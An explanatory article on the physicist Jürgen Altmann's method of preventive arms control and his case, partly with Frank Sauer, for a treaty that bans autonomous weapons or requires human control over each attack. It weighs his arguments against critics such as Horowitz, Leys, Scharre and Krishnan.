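# Jürgen Altmann's case for preventive arms control of autonomous weapons

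## Who is Jürgen Altmann, and how does he decide which weapons to restrict in advance?

Jürgen Altmann is a German physicist and peace researcher, retired from TU Dortmund University. He works on preventive arms control, which means limiting or banning a weapon or military technology by agreement before armed forces have deployed it. Since the early 2000s he has applied it to autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He wants states to prohibit these weapons by treaty. He gives most weight to the danger that they would make war more likely, though he shares the worries about civilians and the laws of war that make up much of the public argument.

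Altmann received his doctorate from the University of Hamburg in 1980 and has studied the technical problems of disarmament since 1985, according to the Toda Peace Institute's profile *Jürgen Altmann*. Germany had little such research at the time. In *Germany*, a short history of disarmament work in the country's physics departments, Altmann recalls that the Volkswagen Foundation offered fellowships from 1984 and funded three research groups from 1988. One was the Bochum Verification Project, whose members studied whether acoustic, seismic and magnetic sensors could help check compliance with limits on military land vehicles and aircraft. The project has continued at Dortmund under Altmann's leadership since 1999, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Physics and Disarmament, TU Dortmund University*.

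Altmann's second line of work, preventive arms control, began around 2000. A new federal government had restored the peace research funding that its predecessor had eliminated, and five of the first projects formed a joint programme on the subject. The programme lasted little more than a year, but it produced the criteria that Altmann has used ever since. His later studies cover "non-lethal" weapons, microsystems, nanotechnology, cyber forces and armed uncrewed vehicles. They are listed in *Jürgen Altmann*, a profile by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that he helped to found in 2009.

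### Why weapons need treaties

In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, Altmann (2026) starts from the difference between regulating civilian technology and regulating weapons. A state can control a dangerous civilian technology by passing laws, licensing users, sending inspectors and jailing offenders. Weapons designers intend harm from the outset, and no authority above governments can set rules for what they build. Each state therefore arms for its own safety, which threatens the others and leaves them all less safe. Altmann calls this the security dilemma, a term he takes from the political scientist John Herz.

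Arms control, the mutual limitation of weapons and forces, is one way out. States have to enter it voluntarily, and it conflicts with their wish to win if war comes anyway. Altmann gives it three goals: to avoid war, above all nuclear war; to limit the damage if war happens; and to save money. When these goals conflict, he puts avoiding war first. A missile shield, for example, might limit damage in a war but push the other side to build more missiles.

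Two kinds of stability matter here. Arms-race stability is high when one side's new weapons do not drive the other side to acquire more. Crisis stability is high when neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first or fast. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) explains that a government that fears a successful surprise attack has a reason to attack first, and that the situation is highly unstable if both sides have that reason.

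He also needs to distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely operated and automatic ones. A human at a distance commands every attack by a remotely operated weapon. An automatic weapon carries out a fixed routine, such as flying a programmed course to a target that somebody has already chosen. In a statement to a Bundestag subcommittee, *Thesen zur Anhörung „Die Zukunft der globalen Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollarchitektur“*, Altmann (2023) contrasted combat aircraft under human remote control with weapons whose computers control the selection and engagement of targets. Some weapons are hard to classify. In 2005 he conceded that a cruise missile is in one sense an armed system that approaches and attacks a target autonomously, and in another sense much like an artillery shell.

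### The four steps and the ten criteria

In his lecture slides *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2017) divides the life of a weapon into research, development, testing, acquisition, use, modernisation and retirement. Preventive limits apply before acquisition. Altmann bases the case for acting this early on the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and once the superpowers had deployed these weapons, they found it very difficult to agree on reductions.

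His procedure has four steps:

1. Analyse the technology: what properties a weapon would have, how its effect would travel and what it would do to a target.
2. Analyse the military side: likely uses and targets, unusual ways of using it, collateral damage.
3. Assess both against a list of criteria.
4. If the assessment is bad, devise possible limits, together with ways to verify that states keep them.

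Ideally, governments would then take up the proposal and negotiate. The ten criteria for step three come from Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling, whom Altmann credits for the list. They fall into three groups:

- **Law and treaties:** prevent dangers to existing or intended arms-control treaties; observe humanitarian law; allow no utility for weapons of mass destruction.
- **Stability:** prevent destabilisation of the military situation; prevent a technological arms race; prevent proliferation.
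- **People and society:** prevent dangers to humans, to the environment and sustainable development, to societal and political systems, and to infrastructure.

The third group deals mainly with peacetime, since war endangers people by definition and humanitarian law already covers that.

In his 2026 article, Altmann names ten treaties in which he sees preventive elements: the Antarctic Treaty (1959), the partial nuclear test ban (1963), the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (1972), the convention against environmental modification (1977), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), the protocol on blinding lasers (1995) and the comprehensive test ban (1996). Some are better precedents than others. The laser protocol closely fits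 the idea of preventive arms control. Chemical weapons had already killed on a large scale in the First World War, so the 1993 convention is preventive only in that it also forbids developing new ones. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, and the comprehensive test ban has never entered into force.

Altmann uses missile defence as an example of preventive arms control, and it shows partial success at best. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued publicly that defences could not protect against nuclear missiles and would lead both sides to build more of them. Altmann writes that such arguments played a role in the 1972 agreements, which strictly limited defences and moderately limited missiles, but did not restrict multiple warheads. Technical criticism also helped turn the United States away from space-based beam weapons around 1990, but in January 2025 President Trump revived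 the aim of a full national missile defence. Overall, Altmann concludes that the qualitative arms race did not slow significantly during the Cold War or after it.

### The method applied to nanotechnology

Altmann demonstrates his method most fully in his book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), which the publisher presents as the first systematic treatment of the subject. The openly available 2005 report gives the same analysis in shorter form. Nanotechnology deals with structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres, from the size of a single atom to that of a large molecule. For Altmann's purposes, its main products were much smaller and more powerful computers, and the small weapons and vehicles that could use them to steer themselves.

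The United States dominated military nanotechnology research. Between a quarter and a third of its federal nanotechnology money went to military work, and Altmann estimated that it outspent the rest of the world by a factor of 4 to 10. He makes plain that much of the calculation is guesswork. He had a US figure of $243 million for 2003 and a British one of about €2.1 million for 2001. He assumed that France and the Netherlands spent about as much as Britain, and scaled Russian and Chinese spending from each country's total military research budget. That gave $30 million to $40 million for all other countries, and he widened the resulting ratio to 4 to 10 to be cautious. The precise ratio is not very reliable, but the US lead is hard to doubt, because even tripling the Russian and Chinese guesses would add only $6 million.

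He sorted potential applications into time bands: the next five years, five to ten, ten to twenty, more than twenty, and a speculative class for those that the laws of nature do not rule out. He put battlefield sensors smaller than a millimetre and firearms without metal in the five-to-ten-year band. He gave a range of five to twenty years for autonomous vehicles, very small robots, small satellites that could attack other satellites, and implants for soldiers, though he marked the timing of the implants as unclear.

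The analysis ended in recommendations for seven areas.

| Area | Proposed limit | Size or period |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed sensors | Ban on self-contained sensor systems, military and civilian | Below 3–5 cm |
| New conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free small arms and munitions; ban on very small missiles; keep and update the CFE Treaty | Missiles below 0.2–0.5 m |
| Body manipulation | Moratorium on implants and other changes without a direct medical reason | 10 years, renewable |
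| Autonomous systems | Ban on re-usable armed mobile systems without crew; numerical caps on unarmed ones | Above 0.2–0.5 m |
| Small mobile systems | General ban, military and civilian, with narrow exceptions such as surgery and planetary exploration | Below 0.2–0.5 m |
| Small satellites and launchers | Ban on all space weapons; notification and inspection of small satellites | No size limit |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Uphold and clarify the two conventions; add a compliance protocol to the biological one | No size limit |

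The CFE Treaty is the now-defunct 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the numbers of tanks, artillery, aircraft and helicopters and provided for inspections. The sizes in the table were chosen for practical reasons. Inspectors can see a 20-centimetre robot with the naked eye. A threshold below one metre exempts the drones, torpedoes and cruise missiles that armed forces already owned, because Altmann did not want a ban on new weapons to require scrapping old ones.

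### Armed autonomous systems, criterion by criterion

Altmann's first criterion concerns existing treaties, and he found that armed autonomous systems could undermine the CFE Treaty. The treaty's definitions did not mention crews, so robotic tanks resembling ordinary ones would count against its ceilings. But new types might fall outside the definitions. He gives the example of a tank weighing less than 16.5 tonnes with an electromagnetic gun of less than 75 millimetres calibre.

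Humanitarian law was the second and harder problem. A soldier must distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when an enemy is wounded or wants to surrender. Altmann thought this took roughly human intelligence, which machines would not reach for at least a decade. Until then, he argued, autonomous decisions to fire would break the law. He raised no objection under the third criterion, use for mass destruction, although he later asked states not to introduce new kinds of uncrewed carriers for nuclear weapons.

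The systems did worst on stability. At close range, fast-reacting machines would put both sides under pressure to attack quickly, and a mistaken movement could start a war. The systems also did badly on the arms-race criterion, because they seemed likely to do traditional military jobs better and every rival would want them. That demand would lead to proliferation.

Altmann found fewer problems under his peacetime criteria. On danger to humans, he expected police forces to keep a person involved in the decision for constitutional reasons, but he saw a grey area in occupied countries and a risk of accidents on routine patrols. He mentioned aircraft crashes as a danger to infrastructure. He listed no dangers to the environment or political systems from full-sized autonomous weapons. He was more concerned about very small robots, because they could spy on people or kill them covertly.

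So five criteria count clearly against these weapons, two count weakly against them, and three yield no recorded objection. In step four, Altmann looked for benefits that a ban would prevent. He found almost no civilian benefits, apart from robot guards and police robots for hostage situations. He did find military benefits in more agile vehicles, fewer dead soldiers and perhaps lower costs, but he called them secondary in view of the dangers.

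Altmann's proposed ban on vehicles "without crew" included remotely operated ones because an army could deploy them in large numbers and later secretly switch them to autonomous operation. If states refused the ban, he wanted them to at least require a human decision for every use of a weapon.

### Does the method pick out the right weapons?

Altmann states explicitly in 2026 that failing a single criterion is enough to start a search for limits. This is a very low threshold, since his nanotechnology study found arms-race motives for practically every application and a danger of proliferation in all areas. Taken literally, the rule would require a search for limits on better batteries and faster-changing camouflage as well as on autonomous weapons. The ten criteria therefore narrow the choice less than they appear to. Altmann does most of the selecting afterwards, when he judges how serious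 a danger is, what drawbacks a ban would have and whether anyone could verify compliance.

The ratings also involve judgement. In a footnote, Altmann concedes "a certain arbitrariness" in marking applications as negative, neutral or positive, and calls it unavoidable because of special cases. The list has no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, though in 2023 he told the Bundestag subcommittee that military stability should be the main criterion for arms control in general.

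The weighing in step four is Altmann's protection against banning too much, and it works reasonably well for civilian uses. He rejected a size limit on satellites because small ones are useful, and he exempted medical implants entirely. He is stricter about military benefits. He considered whether UN peace forces might need the weapons he wanted to ban and agreed that the weapons would add to the forces' fighting power, but concluded that this gain could not balance the general dangers. A reader who thinks that a technological lead deters war would want a longer argument for that conclusion.

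Matthew Sharp, reviewing Altmann's *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) for the American Physical Society, praised its "clear framework" for judging technology before it arrives, but found the book dry and complained that it largely ignores ethical questions. He also reported a more basic objection, that nobody can develop the good technologies without the bad ones. This objection is weaker against Altmann than it first seems, because most of his limits apply to finished systems that an inspector can see and don't restrict the underlying science.

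The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quotes the nanotechnology advocate Mike Treder's opening description of the book as "deeply researched and carefully worded". But in *Nanotechnology at War* (2007), Treder said its most controversial thesis was that national armed forces may no longer be able to guarantee security, so the world should move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. Airminded's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007), a post on a history blog, replied that people had said the same about bombers and atomic bombs and that humanity had so far survived without uniting, though it did not find this very reassuring. The seven limits do not depend on the thesis, because they are ordinary treaties between states. The monopoly of force is part of Altmann's longer-term view, for a time when dangerous technologies may become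 too small and widespread for traditional inspection.

Terrorists pose a more immediate problem, since they sign no treaties. Altmann replies that they lack the money, scientists and test ranges to develop sophisticated weapons, and would mostly get them through exports or black markets from states that had built them first. His argument is plausible for metal-free guns or micro-robots, but much weaker for armed drones, which irregular groups have assembled from parts sold to hobbyists.

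By 2026 the forecasts had a mixed record. A later re-check of the 2006 estimates found about a third of them roughly right and postponed the rest by five to ten years. Sensors the size of dust grains have not become standard equipment, and Altmann's 2026 article still describes enhanced soldiers as a future possibility. Crewless weapons arrived more or less on time. In 2005 he thought a ban on them was feasible, partly because most armed forces had none and the United States would only have had to give up the option of putting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones. Dozens of states now have armed drones, so it is too late for a preventive ban on remotely operated armed aircraft.

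The size limits are also outdated. Altmann wanted to keep hobbyists from flying anything smaller than 0.2 or 0.5 metres outside their homes. Camera drones of that size are now ordinary consumer products, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used small armed ones in very large numbers. He chose the word "re-usable" to exempt cruise missiles, but it would also have exempted the larger one-way attack drones that have since become common. He identified the kind of danger correctly but set some of the limits in the wrong place, which is a real weakness in a method that depends on setting them early.

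## Why does he think autonomous weapons would make war more likely?

Armed autonomous systems did worst on the stability criteria in Altmann's 2005 assessment. He later worked out the reasons in detail with Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They published a short version as a blog post, *Speed Kills* (2016), and the full argument in the journal *Survival*. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, mention the legal and ethical objections only briefly and concentrate on what happens between states that own such weapons. Their main argument has six steps:

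1. An autonomous weapon reacts faster than a remotely operated one, which gives its owner an advantage in battle.
2. The technology is mostly software and civilian parts, so other states can obtain it.
3. Once one state deploys such weapons, its rivals will follow, because they cannot afford to be slower.
4. When both sides have them, neither can leave time for a human decision at close range.
5. Nobody can test in advance how two hostile systems will interact.
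6. A false signal can therefore start an exchange of fire that nobody ordered and nobody has time to stop.

They add a separate argument about deliberate attack, which is that cheap swarms would tempt states to strike first.

### Would other states follow the first one?

A remotely operated aircraft has to send its pictures to an operator and wait for a command. Transmission takes up to a few seconds, and the operator's decision may take minutes. An autonomous aircraft avoids both delays and can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how to compete.

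Other states could fairly easily follow the first to build autonomous weapons. A government that wants nuclear weapons needs ore, centrifuges and a large state programme, which export controls can target. Autonomous weapons could use civilian technology, such as the laser scanners that help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. The price of these scanners had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Software costs nothing to copy, and hackers can steal it. Altmann and Sauer thought that engineers could already convert a remotely operated drone to fire whenever a simple program recognised a pattern.

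They support this with two pieces of evidence. In October 2016 the US Defense Department demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones that made decisions collectively and adjusted their own formation. The number of states with armed drones also rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Neither is direct evidence about autonomous weapons, since the Perdix drones carried no weapons and the count covers remotely operated aircraft. The count is also uncertain. The ten include Somalia and Nigeria, and the database behind it soon listed 28 states because it had added those with only development programmes or demonstrators. Armed drones did continue to spread, however.

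Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, doubts that autonomy will spread so easily. He grants that someone may soon program a cheap drone to attack anything that moves. But he expects only the most advanced armed forces to build weapons that make a difference against the US military in the near and medium term, because such weapons are complicated and becoming more so. Altmann and Sauer also expect differences in quality, though they don't think the leaders can stay ahead for long. The disagreement matters a great deal for terrorism and small wars, but less for the rest of Altmann and Sauer's argument, because two capable rivals are enough for a dangerous crisis.

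Another objection is that there is no arms race. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) counts a situation as an arms race only if military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year. The US spent about $5 billion on defence AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, far too little to qualify. But Scharre thinks there is a real security dilemma over speed, in which each state automates to keep up with the others' reaction times and all of them end up with less control. That dilemma is enough for Altmann and Sauer's argument, because arms-race stability in their sense doesn't depend on how much either side spends.

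### Two swarms and a false alarm

Two hostile states might have swarms patrolling close to each other during a severe crisis. If one swarm attacked, it could wipe out the other in the seconds its missiles take to arrive. Each side's software would therefore have to respond to signs of an attack immediately or lose the chance to respond. If one side's software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its swarm would fire, and the other swarm, now under real attack, would fire back. A software bug or a sudden turn by the other swarm could have the same effect.

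Neither state can rule this out by testing, because neither will let the other test against its swarm. Each can test its software only against copies of itself or guesses about the opponent. Leys adds that experience may not help much, because both sides will keep updating their systems, and what they learn from one pair of systems may not apply to the next. Making a weapon perfectly predictable wouldn't solve the problem either, since a more adaptable enemy could exploit it.

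Altmann and Sauer point out that civilian software already gets into such loops. In April 2011 the Amazon price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, while the rival's program set its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule might have been sensible alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round. This is good evidence that programs can interact in ways their owners never intended, but poor evidence that they can do so too fast for people to intervene, because the price climbed for weeks and either seller could have stepped in at any time.

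The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a closer match on speed. High-frequency trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of US share prices, which stopped when automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer stress that states have no equivalent of the stock market authority that can halt everyone at once. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because programs that trade all day give a bad interaction far more chances to start than weapons on patrol, which hardly ever fire.

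Their third comparison is with the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people checked and held back. They had 10 to 30 minutes for missiles and hours for bombers. These incidents show that false alarms happen even in systems where a mistake could start a nuclear war, and that human doubt can keep them from leading to an attack. They don't show how reliable the human check is, since one failure might have meant nuclear war and the record contains only successes. An officer also has more reason to wait before launching a nuclear strike than before shooting at drones.

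An owner who programs a swarm to hold fire has a reason to relax that rule when a crisis is at its worst, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine can wait until it is sure because it has no instinct for self-preservation, but its owner can still change the rule. However, the article also describes swarms as cheap and disposable, and a commander can accept losing something disposable. The argument that there is pressure to fire first is therefore much more convincing when the swarm is protecting an aircraft carrier than when only the drones are at stake.

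### How a small risk adds up

A hypothetical example, not taken from Altmann, shows how much a human pause could reduce the risk of an accidental exchange of fire. Suppose that opposing swarms have 600 close encounters during a crisis, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm that triggers fire. The chance of at least one exchange is 1 − 0.9999^600, or about 6%. If a human has to approve each shot and stops 99% of the false alarms, the risk per encounter falls to one in a million and the total risk to about 0.06%.

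Other inputs give very different answers:

| False alarms that trigger fire | Human check | Chance of at least one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | None | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stops half | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Stops 99% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 0.06% |

The last two rows are equal, so software that is a hundred times more reliable would do as much good as the human. But nobody could measure the error rate beforehand, for the reasons given above. The calculation also assumes that every false shot leads to an exchange and that errors are independent. If all the drones run the same software, they may make errors at the same time. In the extreme case, the chance of any error in the whole crisis would be only 1 in 10,000, but the error would then occur in all 600 encounters.

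The 99% is probably too high if the human has only seconds. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes experiments in which people with a very reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with none. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its advice when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz also attributes the Patriot missile battery's attacks on friendly forces in 2003 to false confidence in the system's identification of targets. A remotely operated weapon may therefore be little safer than an autonomous one unless its operator has enough time to question the machine.

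### Would commanders want weapons they cannot control?

Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examined two characteristics of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control, according to GovAI's summary of his talk on it. His main objection to the pessimists, as he puts it in 2026, is that many of them expect states to act against their own interests. He argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can fully control, and that leaders don't want to limit their own options in a crisis.

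Altmann and Sauer accept that this motive exists, and note that the fear of high-speed friendly fire already encourages armed forces to keep people involved, but they think competition will override it. Scharre gives an example of pressure overriding caution even when no enemy was involved. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the US military carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect because of its schedule. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people, and development continued.

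Horowitz's argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, his main subject in 2026, because a mistake there would be catastrophic. It is weaker for a small drone, whose loss or misfire looks tolerable until it leads to a larger conflict. But NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that autonomy in conventional weapons could pose a "large risk" to stability in a crisis, since fighting at machine speed can also mean losing faster. A nuclear state that fears a sudden defeat might then adopt riskier launch procedures. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users still overrate the technology, and says no empirical evidence can yet settle the dispute.

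### Is it safer to lose a machine than a crew?

Leys is more optimistic about what happens once a confrontation has begun. In January 2016 Iran detained ten US Navy sailors, which caused an outcry in the United States. When China seized an uncrewed US Navy submersible that December, the public reaction was muted. Leys imagines American and Chinese autonomous aircraft colliding over the South China Sea and concludes that such weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". Governments would send more patrols because no pilots would be at risk, but they would face less pressure for revenge.

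Both halves of that claim fit the events of June 2019, when Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian general said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft nearby. So the lack of a crew may have made the attack more likely and the retaliation less likely. In the calculation above, there are more encounters but less damage from each, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

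Autonomy might also give leaders an excuse to back down, because they could treat an attack as a malfunction. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes, though he admits that governments may well blame the weapon's owner anyway. He also describes a case worse than anything in Altmann and Sauer's swarm scenario. In it, American autonomous submersibles sink a Chinese cruiser two weeks into a war because their commanders can't reach them to signal that a ceasefire has begun. China breaks off the negotiations, and the United States has to admit that it can't call its weapons back.

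### The temptation to strike first

A state might also start a war on purpose. Altmann and Sauer argue that three features of autonomous swarms together encourage this. The attacker risks no soldiers, so going to war is politically easier, especially in a democracy. The drones are cheap, and they are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer grant that none of these features would be radically new by itself.

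There is little evidence on whether autonomous weapons make going to war politically easier. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. This result counts against the general idea, but Russia is a poor place to test a claim that is mainly about democracies.

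The most serious risk involves nuclear forces. A small drone can carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, but that could be enough to damage an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, or to kill a leader. Underwater vehicles could help to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Altmann and Sauer argue that the possibility of such attacks would make nuclear states more nervous and distrustful, though they don't predict that an attack would disarm any of them.

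Horowitz thinks the threat to nuclear forces is easy to overstate. To destroy mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would take a huge number of sensors, and small underwater vehicles have limited power and poor communications. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the peace research institute SIPRI, are closer to Altmann. They warn that autonomous systems able to attack nuclear forces may threaten a state's ability to retaliate. They also warn that AI outside nuclear systems may leave less time for decisions, and that advice from a program with opaque reasoning can push a leader towards acting.

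Bombers on the ground are much easier targets than submarines. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks inside Russia and damaged or destroyed several bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. The drones were mainly remote-controlled. The attack confirmed that cheap drones can reach nuclear forces, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Altmann and Sauer limit their claims about escalation to comparable opponents, writing that the mechanisms would not take effect if only one side had autonomous weapons. This is right for false alarms between swarms, but it seems to concede too much about deliberate attacks. An attack does a government the least political damage when it risks no soldiers and the enemy can't reply in kind.

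### What happened in the war games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes the most relevant wargame. In it, China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asian conflict, and all of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to an account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States and Japan held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with a single destroyer, which baffled the American players.

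When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The Americans said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

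RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves suggests two other causes. The Americans misunderstood a plan that a machine had made, and players on the Chinese side found it easy to attack uncrewed vehicles. No swarms exchanged fire over a false alarm. The game therefore supports Altmann's conclusion better than his mechanism. It also casts doubt on the reassuring part of Leys's argument, because attacks on uncrewed vehicles led step by step to attacks on crewed ones.

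RAND judged that escalation is least likely when humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when it is the other way round. The American and Japanese players were closer to the safer arrangement and lost the initiative as a result. That would give real commanders a reason to abandon the arrangement, much as Altmann and Sauer expect. But this was one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

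*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which cites the *Survival* article, takes up the same two worries but does not test them in this way. It lists shorter decision times and the spread of capabilities among the factors common to all three pathways it traces, and recommends them as priorities for further investigation.

Some of the danger may come from gaps in ordinary traffic rules. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, ran a war game about uncrewed ships and aircraft for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Breaking Defense, he found that existing agreements either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, or cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. Clearer rules could make close encounters less dangerous without banning any weapon.

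## What does he want prohibited, and how have states responded?

Altmann published his most detailed proposal in 2013. His first choice, as in 2005, was to ban new armed vehicles without a human operator on board, including remotely operated ones. The ban would cover land, sea, air and space. States could keep unarmed vehicles for reconnaissance and communication.

Altmann defined armed uncrewed vehicles so broadly that the term covers cruise missiles and torpedoes, which the US Defense Department leaves out of its own definition. He didn't want to make states scrap old weapons, so he exempted existing missiles with pre-programmed targets. He also exempted weapons that fire automatically or search for a target, provided they existed in 2000, recognise targets in a simple way, and act in situations where a human could not react in time. Most of these are torpedoes or systems that defend ships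 and airspace at close range.

At the time only the United States, Britain, Israel and Iran seemed to have deployed armed drones, so a ban would not have required most governments to give up weapons they already had. Altmann still thought a comprehensive ban improbable, because the Americans, British and Israelis relied on drone strikes in the Middle East and other powers would want to keep the same option. The withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan, planned for 2014, gave him some hope, later disappointed, because it would remove one urgent motive for such strikes.

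### The fallback of 2013

Altmann proposed narrower rules in case states refused the full ban. He kept three from his nanotechnology study: a human decision on every release of a weapon, a ban on vehicles smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres, and a ban on space weapons. He now wanted states to write the requirement for a human decision into humanitarian law, with the exceptions for older automatic weapons. He also opposed new kinds of uncrewed nuclear-weapon carriers, including uncrewed replacements for crewed bombers, and proposed numerical limits on the remaining remotely operated vehicles.

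He took the numerical limits from the CFE Treaty, but its definition of a combat aircraft set no minimum size. Read literally, it would have required a state at its ceiling to scrap a fighter jet for every armed micro-drone it added. Altmann expected states to demand separate limits for small aircraft, so he suggested size classes based on the empty vehicle's mass.

| Uncrewed vehicle | Thresholds between size classes | Traditional equivalent |
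|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 100 kg and 1,000 kg | 10–20 tonnes |
| Attack helicopter | 50 kg and 500 kg | 1–8 tonnes |
| Ground vehicle | 100 kg and 1,000 kg | At least 16.5 tonnes for a tank under the CFE Treaty |

Large numbers of light aircraft could also carry out a surprise attack, so Altmann wanted to cap them at no more than a few times the limits for full-sized aircraft, which ran from hundreds to a few thousand per country. That would allow a large state perhaps ten thousand light drones. In Ukraine each side now uses up that many within weeks, and neither would accept such a cap while the war lasts. Altmann gave armed boats a low priority because they carried light weapons and seemed to have little effect on military stability. Ukraine has since sunk Russian warships with explosive sea drones.

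### From banning vehicles to requiring a human

In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that a ban on autonomous weapons would cover a military practice, not artificial intelligence or robotics as such. They argued that restricting the technology itself would be futile and would also block useful products such as self-driving cars. Their model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes while leaving armies free to use lasers for other purposes.

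The precedent helps on that point but is not a complete match. The protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, so a weapon's design can show that it is illegal, but a drone that obeys Altmann's rule may be physically identical to one that breaks it. Armies could also give up blinding lasers without losing much military capability, whereas Altmann himself argues that autonomy gives its owner an important advantage in speed.

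Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, still thought a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best, but conceded that it was too late for one because around 40 countries already had armed drones and would not give them up soon. He now called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons alone, which states could write as a positive duty to keep each attack under the control of a responsible and accountable human. He would exempt close-in defences with an automatic mode, such as the American Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

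With a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, negotiators would argue less about the line between automatic and autonomous weapons, but they would have to settle what counts as control. Supporters usually call for meaningful human control, which requires an accountable person with enough information and time to decide on each attack. A soldier who presses a button whenever a computer proposes a target would not meet that standard.

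### Three alternatives to a ban

Altmann and Sauer considered three weaker agreements in 2017 and rejected all of them.

The first was a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons, which would give states time to study the risks and benefits. They thought it unlikely and unwise, because the technology also has civilian uses and a state could break the agreement very easily. This is a poor reason for preferring a ban, which a state could break just as easily. They partly answer this objection by saying that a permanent ban might offer enough advantages to persuade governments to pay for proper checks.

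The next option was a code of conduct, under which states would promise to follow humanitarian law and review new weapons more rigorously. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires such reviews, but few states carry them out and none has to publish the results. Altmann and Sauer were more concerned that a code about lawful use would not stop two swarms from starting a war by accident, even if both complied with the law.

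They also considered a pact among the leading military powers, which could agree to keep their swarms apart or never to use autonomous weapons against nuclear forces. They doubted that any capable state would accept so large a loss of military capability. But the complete ban they propose would take away even more, so this objection applies at least as strongly to it. A pact would not address the humanitarian concerns, as they say, but it would deal directly with the danger they consider most neglected, and far fewer states would have to sign it.

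### The replies to Krishnan and Arkin

Armin Krishnan, a political scientist who wrote a book on killer robots in 2009, thought states would refuse to ban autonomous weapons. He also feared that if Western states held back, others would go ahead. Instead of a ban, he proposed restrictions. A weapon could attack only inside a "kill box", an area that reconnaissance had shown to contain only military targets. Armies would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and limit their range and firepower. A safety switch would disable a weapon after a set time or a permanent loss of contact, and no weapon could run software that kept learning.

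Altmann agreed that such restrictions would be better than nothing. His main reply was that the first two would remove much of the military advantage. Refugees may walk into a kill box after the army has checked it, so somebody might have to watch the area by live video. An army with a person watching gains much less from letting the machine decide. Altmann also thought a ban on learning software would be very difficult to define or verify.

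Altmann's reply works well for a town but is much weaker for the open sea, or for a stretch of front line that civilians left years ago. In such places, a military could easily meet Krishnan's conditions and still gain speed. Krishnan was also less firmly against prohibition than his book suggests, since he signed a statement in 2010 that demanded one.

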